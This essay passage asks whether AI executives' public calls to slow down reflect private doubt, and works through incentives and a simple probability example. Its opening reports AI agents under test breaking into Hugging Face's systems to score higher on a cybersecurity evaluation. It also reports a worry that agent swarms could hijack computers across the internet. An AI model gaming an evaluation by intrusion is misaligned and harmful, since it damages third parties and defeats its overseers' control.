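Leaders can also learn from disasters. In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said that AI development might have to go slowly enough for society to prepare.

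The attack also complicates premise 4, because the agents were disobedient. But this wasn't a useful substitute for a clerk's refusal, because a clerk who refuses warns the owner before the owner does any damage. The agents did something nobody had asked for, and OpenAI had to deal with the consequences afterwards.

Learning from failure works only if people survive the failure and notice it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He has a stake in the industry, and he presents this as a worry, not a certainty. But if he is even roughly right, leaders will learn the same lesson next time from a much more damaging failure.

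Rivals can correct a leader by winning over the customers she has served badly. But competition can also stop her from acting on doubts she already has. Axios compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. A chief executive might believe her company is moving too fast but carry on because she expects her rivals to. Someone who judged her by her behaviour would wrongly conclude she had no doubts.

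### What leaders said in 2026

Some people with great power over AI have publicly expressed doubt. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity would soon have "almost unimaginable power", and that it was deeply unclear whether its social, political and technological systems were mature enough to wield it. In his September essay, he called on companies to slow, but not halt, the improvement of their models.

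When others proposed slowing down in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He said he had since changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else.

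In *From AI race to AI brakes*, Sharma (2026) reports that Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also admit such evaluators. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow down, although companies could choose not to release what they developed.

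President Trump was less worried. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

The calls for caution don't necessarily express self-doubt. Amodei's are mostly about the speed of the industry and the maturity of society, and someone can have grave doubts about both while being sure of himself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, comes closer to self-doubt. He recalls asking himself early on whether to work on AI at all, and says that Anthropic has surely "made many mistakes". But he also thinks its record vindicates its overall strategy. He still opposes a pause and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves that judgment to the company itself.

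Trump was dismissing other people's fears about AI, which doesn't show how much he trusts his own judgment. His remark was also a poor guide to what his administration would do. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators.

### Why public doubt is weak evidence of private doubt

A call for caution can be good for business. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially submitted draft papers for a possible share listing, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement". Amodei himself writes that many recruits have chosen Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that a coordinated slowdown would not require companies to give up their commercial advantage.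 This doesn't make him insincere, but a leader without any private doubts might have said much the same.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a leader has serious private doubts. If 60% of leaders with doubts call for a slowdown, and 40% of leaders without them do so because it suits their companies, hearing such a call should raise the observer's estimate only to 60%. A costly action can be much more informative. If 30% of leaders with doubts would give up a profitable product, and only 5% of the others would, seeing a leader do it should raise the estimate from 50% to about 86%.

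By this standard, letting in outside evaluators is better evidence than an essay, especially if they can publish findings that embarrass the company. OpenAI's pause in training is harder to interpret. It was probably expensive, but after a breach like that, even a very confident chief executive might have paused to limit the legal and political damage.

Confident statements are also hard to interpret, because a founder who is raising money has good reason to hide his doubts from investors, and a president may hide his from foreign rivals. Leaders' private forecasts would be more useful. If leaders wrote down how likely they thought their major decisions were to succeed, researchers could later compare those estimates with the results and see whether the most powerful were also the most overconfident.
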